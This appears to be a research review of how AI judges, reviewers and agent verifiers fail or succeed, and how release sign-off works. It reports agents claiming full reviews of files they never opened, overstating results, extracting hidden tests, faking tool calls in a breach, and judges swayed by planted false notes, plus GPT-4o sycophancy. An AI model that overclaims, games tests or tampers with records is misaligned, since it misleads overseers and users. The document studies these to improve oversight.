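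This happened even though the researchers trained with a strong judge. Weaker judges also give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet. *Rubric Dropout* measures this by having a stronger model from a different family mark the same answers, then counting the criteria that only the training judge accepted. A wide gap between the two models' marks suggests that training has adapted the answers to one judge's preferences.

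Some answers get credit just for declaring that they are correct or meet the rubric. *OPD Before RL* (2026) searched for such declarations and had a language model regrade the answers that contained them. The judge was told to quote supporting text for each criterion and not to reward the declarations alone. Scores fell, mostly because of the regrading itself. Requiring quotations can expose unsupported claims of success, but an invented trial would pass because the quotations came from the answer being graded, and the judge could quote its description of the trial.

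Scores can also become so high that they no longer distinguish between answers. At one stage of training in the same study, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts.

Researchers have proposed repairs at several stages. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some parts of the score fall while the total rises, because a model focuses on what most of the criteria cover. They compare answers separately on each aspect, so that an aspect covered by many criteria doesn't outweigh the others. *Rubric Dropout* hides a random selection of criteria at each training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to fix faulty rubrics before training begins. These methods make a rubric harder to exploit, but none of them by itself gives the judge a source to check.

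### What AI judges agree and disagree about

AI judges can differ because they see different things in an answer or because they care about different things. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes. The researchers had 21 AI judges choose the better answer in 50,013 pairs. The judges also decided which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as verbosity or factual accuracy. The researchers asked about every attribute twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and kept only consistent replies.

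The table covers cases where two judges chose different winners. The last column gives the share of these cases in which both judges were consistent about the attribute.

| Attribute | Judges agreed which answer had more | Both judges were consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 92.5% | 44.4% |
| Level of detail | 92.5% | 44.1% |
| Assertiveness | 85.0% | 23.8% |
| Final-answer correctness | 66.0% | 9.9% |
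| Factual accuracy | 64.2% | 14.8% |

Two judges answering at random would agree half the time. These judges agreed much more often on what they could see in the text than on what they would have had to check. Hallucination, the invention of facts, was an exception. They agreed 89.2% of the time about which answer had more of it, but that doesn't show whether they were good at spotting inventions or relied on the same visible clues.

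Cao and colleagues also compared the attributes with the verdicts that came with their 17 datasets. The more assertive answer was preferred in 64.9% of usable pairs and the more elaborate one in 64.7%. The answer that judges considered more accurate was preferred in 73.7% of pairs. These figures describe the datasets' own verdicts, which came from people, AI models and benchmarks, so they don't measure the biases of the 21 judges. Like Hosking and colleagues' correlations, they also don't show that assertiveness itself causes an answer to be preferred.

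The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each attribute mattered in the judges' own choices. On a scale where the average attribute has an importance of 1, final-answer correctness scored 3.9, factual accuracy 1.2, verbosity 0.8, assertiveness 0.6 and elaboration 0.5. The figures for style are probably somewhat low, because verbosity, elaboration and detail overlap and the regression divides their shared effect among them. Still, these judges clearly gave weight to whether an answer seemed correct, though they had more trouble telling whether it actually was.

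The researchers fitted all the judges to the same attribute readings and found that the weights differed between judges. Formatting had the largest positive weight for Mistral Small, and empathy had more weight than correctness for Gemma 3 27B.

Changing the weights raised the judges' average agreement with the datasets' labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. Part of the gain came from pairs in RM-Bench, a test of reward models that varies style and correctness separately. In the pairs the researchers used, the right answer was always plain and the wrong answer was always long and formatted. Several judges came close to perfect agreement on these pairs once the weights favoured plainness. They had learned which style went with the right answers in that dataset, and they would fail if someone formatted those answers.

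### AI reviewers of scientific papers

Peer review is a hard test for a judge that can only read, because a paper's value depends on work done outside it. *LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu et al., 2025) compared 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with AI-written papers on the same topics. The AI system searched the literature, designed experiments and wrote up results, but it predicted those results instead of running the experiments. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers didn't let it report a larger improvement than the matching human paper had.

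Three AI models from 2026 then reviewed all the papers, with a score of 6 out of 10 as the threshold for acceptance.

| AI reviewer | Average score, human papers | Average score, AI papers | Accepted, human papers | Accepted, AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

All three reviewers preferred the papers whose results were made up. They did have some skill at reviewing. On a separate set of human papers, half of them accepted by the conference, GPT-5.5 matched the real decision 80% of the time. But predicted results look the same as measured ones in a PDF, and the reviewers had no data or code to tell them apart.

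Thirteen people with graduate training in computer science judged 15 of the pairs without knowing who had written which paper. They preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 verdicts (56.7%) and the AI paper in 10 (33.3%), and called the other three ties. The sample is small, and the researchers had picked the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers favoured the AI paper most strongly, so the result doesn't show how often people and AI reviewers disagree overall. The human readers also couldn't check the experiments, but they may have noticed weaknesses in the ideas or arguments that the AI reviewers missed.

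In a further test that comes closer to measuring the effect of wording, a language model rewrote human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content, including the reported results. With 40% of the text rewritten, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This 0.25-point gain is about as large as the advantage of the AI-written papers, which ranged from 0.14 to 0.33. The rewriting couldn't have improved the experiments, though it may have made the arguments easier to follow as well as smoother.

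AI reviewers also seemed to mark down bad news. Papers about the risks or failures of AI models scored 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers proposing new methods, even though human reviewers had given both groups the same scores. Among the human-written papers, abstracts with more negative keywords tended to receive lower scores. Among the AI-written papers, whose tone stayed positive, scores rose with the number of negative keywords. The researchers suspect that training models to give positive responses is the cause, but they did not test this.

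*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences. Most models gave higher ratings than human reviewers did, especially to weak papers. Llama 3.3 70B rated papers between 1.5 and 2.4 points higher on a ten-point scale, but GPT-5.4 rated ICLR papers about half a point lower than human reviewers did.

Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity than people did (15 percentage points smaller for GPT-5.4), which complicates the idea that AI judges care mainly about presentation. This may be because language models can follow a badly organised paper more easily than a tired human can. Several models had more to say than people did about reproducibility, meaning whether a paper describes its work well enough for others to repeat it. But these complaints are usually about missing description,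 so a reviewer can make them without trying to reproduce anything, and a paper with invented results can avoid them by describing its imaginary experiments in full.

### Letting the judge search and run code

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary AI judges as "passive observers" that assess answers by how correct they look. It also covers judges that use tools to collect evidence, such as screenshots of a program, or to verify a particular step, such as with a theorem prover. Some judges also inspect the files and trace that an AI agent leaves behind.

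*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) measures whether tools improve an AI judge's choices. The system first decides whether a pair of answers calls for fact-checking, running code or checking maths. For fact-checking, it splits each answer into single claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for support. For code, it runs the program and may write its own tests. A language model then uses these findings to choose between the two answers. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary AI judge.

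To test fact-checking, the researchers had a model write two long factual answers to each prompt, then added errors to one by hand so they knew the correct choice. They tried the tools with two versions of GPT-4o as the ordinary judge. One had a simple instruction to pick the better text. The other had a detailed prompt from the ArenaHard benchmark, with instructions to write its own answer first.

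| Long factual answers | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 63% |
| Simple prompt, with tools | 81% |
| Detailed prompt | 78% |
| Detailed prompt, with tools | 80% |
| Human annotators, ties excluded | 77% |

Tools added 18 points to the simple judge but only two to the well-prompted one. The detailed prompt alone had added 15 points without giving the judge any new evidence. GPT-4o had evidently learned many of the relevant facts already but didn't use them when asked only to pick the better text. Pradhan and Goley's models likewise detected an impossible statistic mainly when told to review the statistics. Improving the prompt takes much less work than searching for every claim, so it makes sense to try it first. A better prompt can't help with facts the model never learned, such as recent events, so search should help more with those than it did here.

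The human figure leaves out ties, which made up 18% of verdicts. If each tie counted as a coin toss, people would have been right about 72% of the time. The annotators were not experts, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the system would do against a specialist with time to look things up.

Tools made a larger difference for difficult programming problems. The researchers paired 310 correct solutions from an existing collection with faulty ones written by GPT-4. Ordinary AI judges chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, worse than guessing. The faulty programs differed slightly in style, and the judges may have preferred writing that resembled their own. When the judges could run the code, the detailed judge's accuracy rose from 38% to 72%, and that of a judge based on the weaker GPT-3.5 rose from 31% to 71%.

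Results for mathematics were mixed. On 116 school-level problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the system chose the right solution only about 56% of the time, and the detailed prompt without tools did better. Running a calculation doesn't help much if the judge sets up the wrong one. On another set of maths problems, the system beat the detailed prompt.

Adding tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points on simple programming tasks, where ordinary judges were already right more than 97% of the time. Running the code may have introduced errors of its own. The researchers examined 30 of the system's mistakes and found that it had used the wrong tool in nine, sometimes checking facts when the better response was a refusal on safety grounds. In 18 cases, the judge was wrong both with and without tools. The fact-checker also relies on a language model to interpret search results and doesn't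 separately verify the pages it finds, so a confidently written but mistaken web page could mislead it.

These experiments used models from the GPT-4 period, and current judges have broader knowledge and use tools better. Checking every claim still takes a lot of work, so it is attractive to check only the doubtful ones. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a way to choose them. A panel of three AI judges labels each claim true or false without any source. When the panel's verdict looks risky, the same judges reassess the claim with a trusted reference. Even a unanimous verdict can be risky, because judges trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

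## AI agents' reports and the records of what they did

An AI agent does a task by using tools to open files, run programs, look things up and change records, often over dozens of steps. It then sends the user a short message about what it did. A reviewer checking a chatbot judges the answer itself, but an agent's message only describes the work. The message can be clear and well organised even when the agent skipped most of the work.

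A reviewer can examine an agent's final message, the trace and the state. The trace records the agent's actions and what its tools returned. The state is the condition in which the agent left the files, databases or applications it worked on.

| Question | Final message | Trace | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read all 240 files? | Its word only | Shows which files it opened | Usually nothing |
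| Did it save the report? | Its word only | Shows the attempt to save | Shows whether the file is there |
| Does the saved total match the bank's figure? | Its word only | Shows the bank's figure | Shows the saved total |
| Did it tell the user what it left out? | Shows what it disclosed | Shows what it left out | Nothing |

Reading a file usually doesn't change it, so a reviewer needs the trace to confirm that the agent read it. But a reviewer can't always confirm from the trace that a change took effect, because a tool may report success without saving anything.

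### Reviews of files the agents never opened

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared agents' messages with their traces. In their test, OverclaimBench, an agent has to review a collection of files, write a short brief and say how it scoped the review. The five tasks are a security audit, an infrastructure review, a decision on whether to release some payments software, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next round of work. Each collection contains 100 to 519 files and is small enough for all eight proprietary models tested to hold in memory at once, so those models could have read every file.

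Twelve models attempted each task 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent's tools returned even one line that appeared in no other file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then labeled each incomplete review by comparing its message with the list of unopened files. When the researchers repeated this step eight times, the model gave the same label every time for 91.1% of the runs, which shows that the labels were stable but not that they were correct.

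| What happened | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Agent left files unopened and said so | 152 | 13.3% |
| Agent left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Agent left files unopened and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% |

Agents left files unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they gave a misleading account, either by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the unopened files. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

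In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one proof but reported that it had read all 240 "in full". Other reports were misleading but contained no false statements. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments software, but it had never opened 85 of them. Compiling a file checks that a computer can process it but doesn't show the model its contents. Claude Opus 5 gave an honest report in one proof review, saying that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and naming 113 unread ones as the main gap.

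The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each collection, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. These figures pool tasks of different difficulty, so some of the gap may come from which tasks produced the false claims. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more (76.8%), though their users knew there was more to check. Their rate was apparently higher because many were checking proofs, where the defects were especially hard to spot.

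Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. In 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. OverclaimBench doesn't count these runs as false claims even if the agent said it had read everything, so the true rate of overclaiming is probably higher than the reported rate.

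Models did not always check the relevant lines even when they read them. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof, it approved the proof in some runs after restating the faulty step in its correct form. In those runs, it also reported that it had checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar proof and reconstructed it from memory.

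Dividing the work among subagents improved coverage. In a separate experiment with six models and 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. With them, the average share of files opened rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. The share of these with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but the total number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 because fewer reviews were incomplete.

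These rates come from tasks designed to be demanding. Simpler sets of tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the results don't show how often agents mislead people in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the misaligned behaviour found.

Training may encourage such reports. If a reviewer rates only the final message, an agent that admits a gap in its work can score lower than one that claims to have finished. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation, but OpenAI blamed similar false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading accounts of 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

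Research reports have the same problem. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by Epoch AI, a research group, in which agents had to invent a way of training AI models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that the agents had not seen. The agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. Their write-ups overstated these results. Epoch AI could measure the gain itself, but someone with only the write-up would have had to trust the agent's account.

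### Checking a report claim by claim

A reviewer with access to the trace and the state still has to find the relevant parts and interpret them correctly. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, an AI reviewer that treats finding evidence and confirming it as separate tasks. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies that it has updated the report. SAURON has to judge 51 recorded events from the agent's work against a rubric of 30 criteria.

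A small model first groups the criteria that are likely to need the same evidence. It also writes a brief summary of the task, which can suggest where to look but can't count as evidence. Another AI model, the investigator, then handles each group.

The investigator makes bounded queries, which return a limited amount of material, instead of receiving the whole trace or state. A broad query might search the trace for bank lookups and return up to 20 matches, and a targeted one might then retrieve a single lookup. For one criterion, the investigator reads the value of the savings goal, $20,000, from the stored data. For another, it compares the Amazon spending in the saved report, $1,147, with the figure the bank returned, $1,832.48. For a third, it checks the order of events in the trace to determine whether the agent consulted the Chase account before reporting the total.

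The investigator submits each finding as a claim, with the type of evidence and its exact location. For example, it might report that the savings goal is $20,000 and cite the field that contains the number. A separate checker retrieves the material from that location. A program compares exact values, while claims that need interpretation go to a model that receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's earlier reasoning can't influence it. If the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim, the checker rejects the claim and gives the reason.

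Finally, the investigator proposes a verdict on each criterion, and SAURON accepts the verdict only if the confirmed claims support it. The mismatch in Amazon spending means the agent failed that criterion, whatever it reported in its message. Each verdict comes with a receipt that lists the claims behind it, so a person can look up the evidence without repeating the investigation. If the investigator runs out of time or budget, the remaining criteria count as unmet.

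Under SAURON's rules, a search with no matches isn't enough to show that something did not happen, because the investigator may have searched for the wrong word or seen only part of the material. To show that the agent never used a certain tool, the checker goes through every recorded tool call.

### What access to the records adds

Sanayei and colleagues tested five AI reviewers on 100 personal-assistant tasks. People had marked about 30% of the tasks' 2,586 criteria as unmet. The F1 scores below measure how well each reviewer identified these unmet criteria. All five reviewers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and could read the agent's final message.

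| Reviewer | Other evidence available | F1 | F1 for criteria about the agent's actions | Cost of the full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | None | 0.65 | 0.77 | $76 |
| Gandalf | State | 0.92 | 0.90 | $388 |
| Archipelago | State | 0.92 | 0.88 | $2,058 |
| AAAJ | State and trace | 0.52 | 0.82 | $235 |
| SAURON | State and trace | 0.96 | 0.97 | $298 |

The two reviewers that could inspect the state did much better than the one that read only the message. Of the two, SAURON, which also used the trace, did slightly better than Gandalf and cost 23% less. Its false positive rate, the share of unmet criteria it passed as met, was about 3%, compared with about 6% for Gandalf.

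AAAJ had access to the same kinds of evidence as SAURON but scored lower than the reviewer that had only the message. Its designers built it for code-generation tasks, so it may have been a poor fit for this test. You et al. also found uneven gains when they compared five evidence-gathering judges on three benchmarks. A judge with the right records can still look in the wrong place or misread what it finds.

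The five reviewers differ in design as well as access, so comparing them can't show how much each kind of evidence contributed. Removing parts of SAURON is more informative. On 860 criteria, removing its access to the trace lowered its F1 by 0.15. Some of the runs had deliberately inserted faults, many of them visible only in the trace, so the loss might be smaller in ordinary work. Removing the independent check of claims lowered F1 by 0.03 and the cost by 40%. Bounded queries mainly save money, since giving the investigator the full trace instead raised F1 by only 0.01 and tripled the cost.

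The researchers also made 637 pairs of runs, each with a faulty and a clean version of the same task. The faults included invented claims, shortcuts and data saves that failed silently. The next table shows how often each reviewer flagged the two versions. When a fault leaves the presentation unchanged, the difference between the two rates is the truth effect.

| Reviewer | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Difference in points |
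|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | 97% | 2% | 95 |
| Autorubric, given the full trace | 84% | 13% | 71 |
| Gandalf, given the full trace | 74% | 7% | 67 |
| AAAJ | 78% | 42% | 36 |
| Gandalf | 52% | 43% | 9 |
| Archipelago | 58% | 50% | 8 |
| Autorubric | 51% | 68% | −17 |

Adding the trace improved Gandalf and Autorubric a lot, but both still did badly when the agent's claims contradicted the state. On those pairs, they flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones, while SAURON's flagging rate was 90 percentage points higher for the faulty runs. A reviewer has to compare the claims with the state to catch such a contradiction, and giving it a longer transcript doesn't make it do so.

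Sanayei and colleagues built the winning system, chose the tasks from an internal collection and designed the faults, so another team might find a smaller advantage. SAURON also led on TRAIL, an existing collection of 148 traces in which people had labelled real errors. There it cost about twice as much as the other reviewers, because ruling out an error can mean going through an entire trace. In the software engineering traces, it correctly identified both the place and the type of only about 10% of errors.

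The tests don't show how well SAURON would work against an agent trained to fool it. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could write text in a file or message to influence the models that check claims. They suggest using SAURON's verdicts as training rewards but have not yet tried this. Agents trained this way might learn to exploit SAURON's weaknesses, as the models trained on rubrics exploited their judges' weaknesses.

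### Running a check instead of reading about it

A language model can read the decisive line in a trace and still excuse what the agent did. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Claw-Eval* when they compared an AI judge with programmed checks. Claw-Eval is a set of 300 tasks, some of which forbid particular actions. It records each run in a trace, in logs kept by the services the agent uses, and in a snapshot of the final state. A program searches the trace and logs for forbidden actions, and any match reduces the run's score to zero.

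The AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, received the full conversation, including every tool call, and the grading program's code. It still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that Claw-Eval's own system had found. It missed only 15 of 118 failures to recover from technical errors, probably because error codes are easy to see in a transcript. When the researchers added the service logs, the judge missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms.

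The judge in this experiment was given the agent's actions, so the results don't fit Ye and colleagues' description of them as a failure of evaluation without access to those actions. The advantage came from applying the rule mechanically. The comparison also starts from the violations Claw-Eval found, so it can't count any that Claw-Eval missed, although a separate human review supported the system's decisions.

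Separate logs are still valuable because agents may tamper with a trace. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. An investigation cited by Smyth and colleagues reported clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the incident. Some of the agents had expected a grader to inspect their traces. A log kept by the service itself is harder for an agent to alter, unless the agent can also break into that service.

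Programmed checks also did better than an AI judge in *OpenComputer*, by Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), which tests agents that operate desktop software. The AI judge read the agent's actions, examined screenshots of the steps it chose as most relevant to each criterion, and could request more. The programmed checks read the files and application data directly. People judged the same 120 completed tasks. The checks agreed with them on 113 (94%), and the AI judge agreed with them on 95 (79%).

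Many of the mistakes were small on screen. An agent might type two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of neighbouring cells, or format the wrong selection. A screenshot of the result could look about right, just as the robot hand seemed to be grasping an object when it was only in front of it. A program that reads the cells doesn't rely on how they look.

But the checks needed many repairs. Wei and colleagues ran them on 450 practice tasks and compared the results with an AI evaluator's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the checks were at fault in 76 of them. An automated process corrected 68 of the 76. On the 120 tasks judged by people, the repairs raised agreement from 85.2% to 94.1%. Much of the checks' advantage over the AI judge therefore came from repairing faults that an AI evaluator had helped to find.

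The comparison also left out 17 tasks that Wei and colleagues excluded from their benchmark because a program could not fully check them. Some depended on how a drawing looked. A program can confirm that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow, but a person or an AI judge may have to look at the picture to tell whether the arrow appears to connect them.

One successful run gives a reviewer only limited evidence that an agent is reliable. Ye and colleagues gave each agent three attempts at every task. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at least once on 82.4% of the text-based tasks but all three times on only 70.4%. When the researchers made tools fail at random, the gap between these two measures grew for every model they tested.

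### When passing the test isn't enough

The final state can look right because the agent found a way around the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that its results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. It detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model submitted intermediate answers containing code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The final answers might have passed, and a reviewer would have needed the trace to see how the model got them.

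An agent can also redefine success by running the tests that came with a task, reporting that they pass and treating this as proof that it has met every requirement. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, try to prevent this by having an AI model list the requirements, based on the original task and basic information about the starting files. The model doesn't see the agent's message, actions or finished work, so the agent's account can't narrow the goal.

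Other models then propose checks, run them and review the results. A critic looks for ways the agent could meet every requirement and still fail, or produce a correct solution that breaks one of them. An ordinary program turns the evidence into a verdict by fixed rules, so no model can award a pass by itself. The system can't verify an outcome from the trace alone and needs at least one successful check of the delivered work. If a necessary check fails to run, the result doesn't count as a pass. Like SAURON, the system records the evidence behind its decision.

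Sun and colleagues tested whether the system could choose the best of five attempts at tasks in a computer terminal. On 36 tasks, some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. The system picked a successful attempt on 30 of these, while a judge that used the same model but read only the transcripts did so on 24. The transcript judge had trouble telling the attempts apart and gave 77% of them scores between 0.45 and 0.55.

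The scoring rule may have helped the new system. It gave credit if a successful attempt was among those ranked highest, even in a tie, and ties are more likely with a handful of verdicts than with finely graded scores. The best published transcript judge on these tasks, which used a different model, also came closer to the new system, at about 28 out of 36.

The system's six failures had three causes. In two, it approved a wrong solution because it relied on evidence that the agent itself had left in the final state. In two others, it rejected the only correct attempt because it read a requirement too literally. In the last two, it couldn't run the checks it needed; one required an image-analysis model that wasn't available.

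In a second experiment, an agent received the results of the checks while it worked. It solved 73 of 87 terminal tasks, compared with 63 without the checks, and 11 of 12 hard maths problems, compared with 8. Each version of the agent tried each task only once. The process with checks took roughly ten times as long, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time the agent had to work and correct itself.

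The system also found an error in a solution that had received full marks from the benchmark. The task was to calculate a property of small matrices quickly, and the answer had to satisfy an equation stated in the instructions. After trying 4,083 inputs, the system found one for which the equation failed. The benchmark had checked correctness on only one matrix of each size. It had timed the solution on hundreds of others but discarded those answers.

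Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. It could equally be an ordinary rounding error, since the failing matrix contains numbers larger than 10²³. The trace gives their view some support, because one of the agent's tests had failed in a similar way and the agent delivered the code anyway.

### A false note can override good evidence

All these systems try to give a judge better evidence, on the assumption that the judge will rely on what it finds. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Grounded but Not Immune* with four AI judges that had the agent's full trace and could run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers used five sets of tasks for which a program or other fixed test had already established whether the agent succeeded.

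Each judge first reviewed a run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with a note saying, without evidence, that a domain expert had reviewed the run and was confident of the opposite verdict, either that the agent had met all the requirements or that it had left some unmet. The researchers measured how often a judge that had originally been right was wrong after reading the note.

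The false note affected every judge and overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the work 0.99. With the note, it confirmed the same 200 rows but lowered the score to 0.70 and failed the agent. Taking the majority of three verdicts makes it less likely that such changes are due to chance, but can't rule it out in every case.

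These judges often abandoned a conclusion they had just confirmed, which goes beyond giving reasonable weight to the opinion of an expert, who might have noticed something they missed. Brown and colleagues had three AI models compare the judges' reasoning with and without the note. When the note overturned a correct verdict, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had first reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note in 67% of cases, and Claude Opus in 75%. The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence to support the note.

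The Claude judges changed correct verdicts somewhat more often in runs where they took more steps to investigate, while the open-weight judges did so less often in such runs. This doesn't show that investigation made the Claude judges easier to mislead, since difficult cases may both take more steps and leave the correct verdict less certain.

In tests with Sonnet 4.6, a note that stated a problem as fact influenced the judge much more than one that asked it to check for the problem. Notes that said "definitely" had more influence than notes that said "might", and notes attributed to an expert had more than notes attributed to an earlier AI judge. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work changed about one in ten correct verdicts. SAURON's instructions already tell the model that writes the task summary not to guess the verdicts, which is a sensible precaution.

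On four of the five sets of tasks, the judges were easier to persuade that good work had failed than that bad work had succeeded. The exception was a set of software repairs, where false claims of success misled the judges more. If a judge's verdicts serve as training rewards, rejecting good work penalises the agent for doing the task correctly.

Brown and colleagues tried four ways to protect Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how often the note made a correct verdict wrong and how often it made a wrong verdict correct.

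| Protection | Correct verdicts made wrong | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Warning not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance based on the judge's past mistakes | 8% | 13% |
| Requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second review of verdicts that the agent failed | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning worked best, but it also prevented many corrections. That loss is smaller than it appears, because the note always contradicted the judge's first verdict, so a judge that simply followed the note would have corrected every mistake. Only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation. The researchers also wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so the warning might work less well against a misleading hint in another form.

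## Company sign-off on AI systems and AI-written work

The people who approve an AI model for release mostly read reports about tests that other people ran, not the model's outputs or traces. Similarly, a consultant or lawyer who signs a document that an AI system helped write may see the finished text but little of the work behind it.

The evidence about these decisions is weaker than the evidence about raters and AI judges. Experiments are scarce because no company releases the same model twice with different paperwork. Most of what is known comes from individual cases and close reading of documents, and the companies themselves wrote some of the most detailed accounts.

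### From test logs to a signature

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets out one way to reach a release decision. It covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. The rules may have changed since, because OpenAI was reportedly rewriting them by August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

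The process starts with automated tests. OpenAI sets a score for each test in advance, and a model that reaches it may have a dangerous level of capability. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how people interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel appointed by the company's leadership. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper tests, such as attempts by experts to misuse the model.

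If the model has crossed a threshold, the panel also needs a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. The panel then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A committee of the board can review the decision and request reports, and the full board can reverse it.

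| Who | What they read | What they may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Staff running the tests | Logs of each attempt | Anything the tests don't cover |
| Safety Advisory Group | The two reports | Individual answers and broken test runs |
| Chief executive | The panel's recommendation and reasons | Test conditions, close calls |
| Board committee | What it asks for | What it didn't know to ask for |
| Public | Results and reasons, sometimes redacted or summarised | Most of the above |

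The last column lists losses that are likely but that nobody has observed. An invented example shows how they could happen. A model attempts 200 hacking tasks and solves 38, or 19%, when the warning score is 20%. According to the logs, a tool crashed in 12 of the failed attempts. Without those, the model solved 38 of 188 tasks, or 20.2%. If the Capabilities Report gives only the 19%, the panel reads an accurate summary saying that the model stayed below the warning score, and the chief executive reads an equally accurate one saying that the panel recommends release.

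The framework partly protects against this by requiring notes on the limits of the evidence and treating a single test result as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. In its later Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI adds that it has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out. But the panel can't allow for the crashes unless someone tells it about them.

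Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) state a more basic objection in the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance analysis, a method for identifying what a text demands, encourages or merely allows. Parts of the framework support their view. The leadership can decide without the panel, and outside expert opinion is optional. If a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as it says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

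The framework requires a model with high capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. How strict this rule is depends on who decides what is sufficient, and the executives who make the final decision also want to release the product. The text can show how much discretion they have, but not how they use it.

The Frontier Governance Framework also requires OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. This gives a later reviewer something specific to check. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety report it prepares under EU rules. It doesn't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

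### How a flattering model passed review

Personality is not one of the framework's three categories. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

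The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
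| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by internal experts | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Nothing, because the release process had no such test | None |

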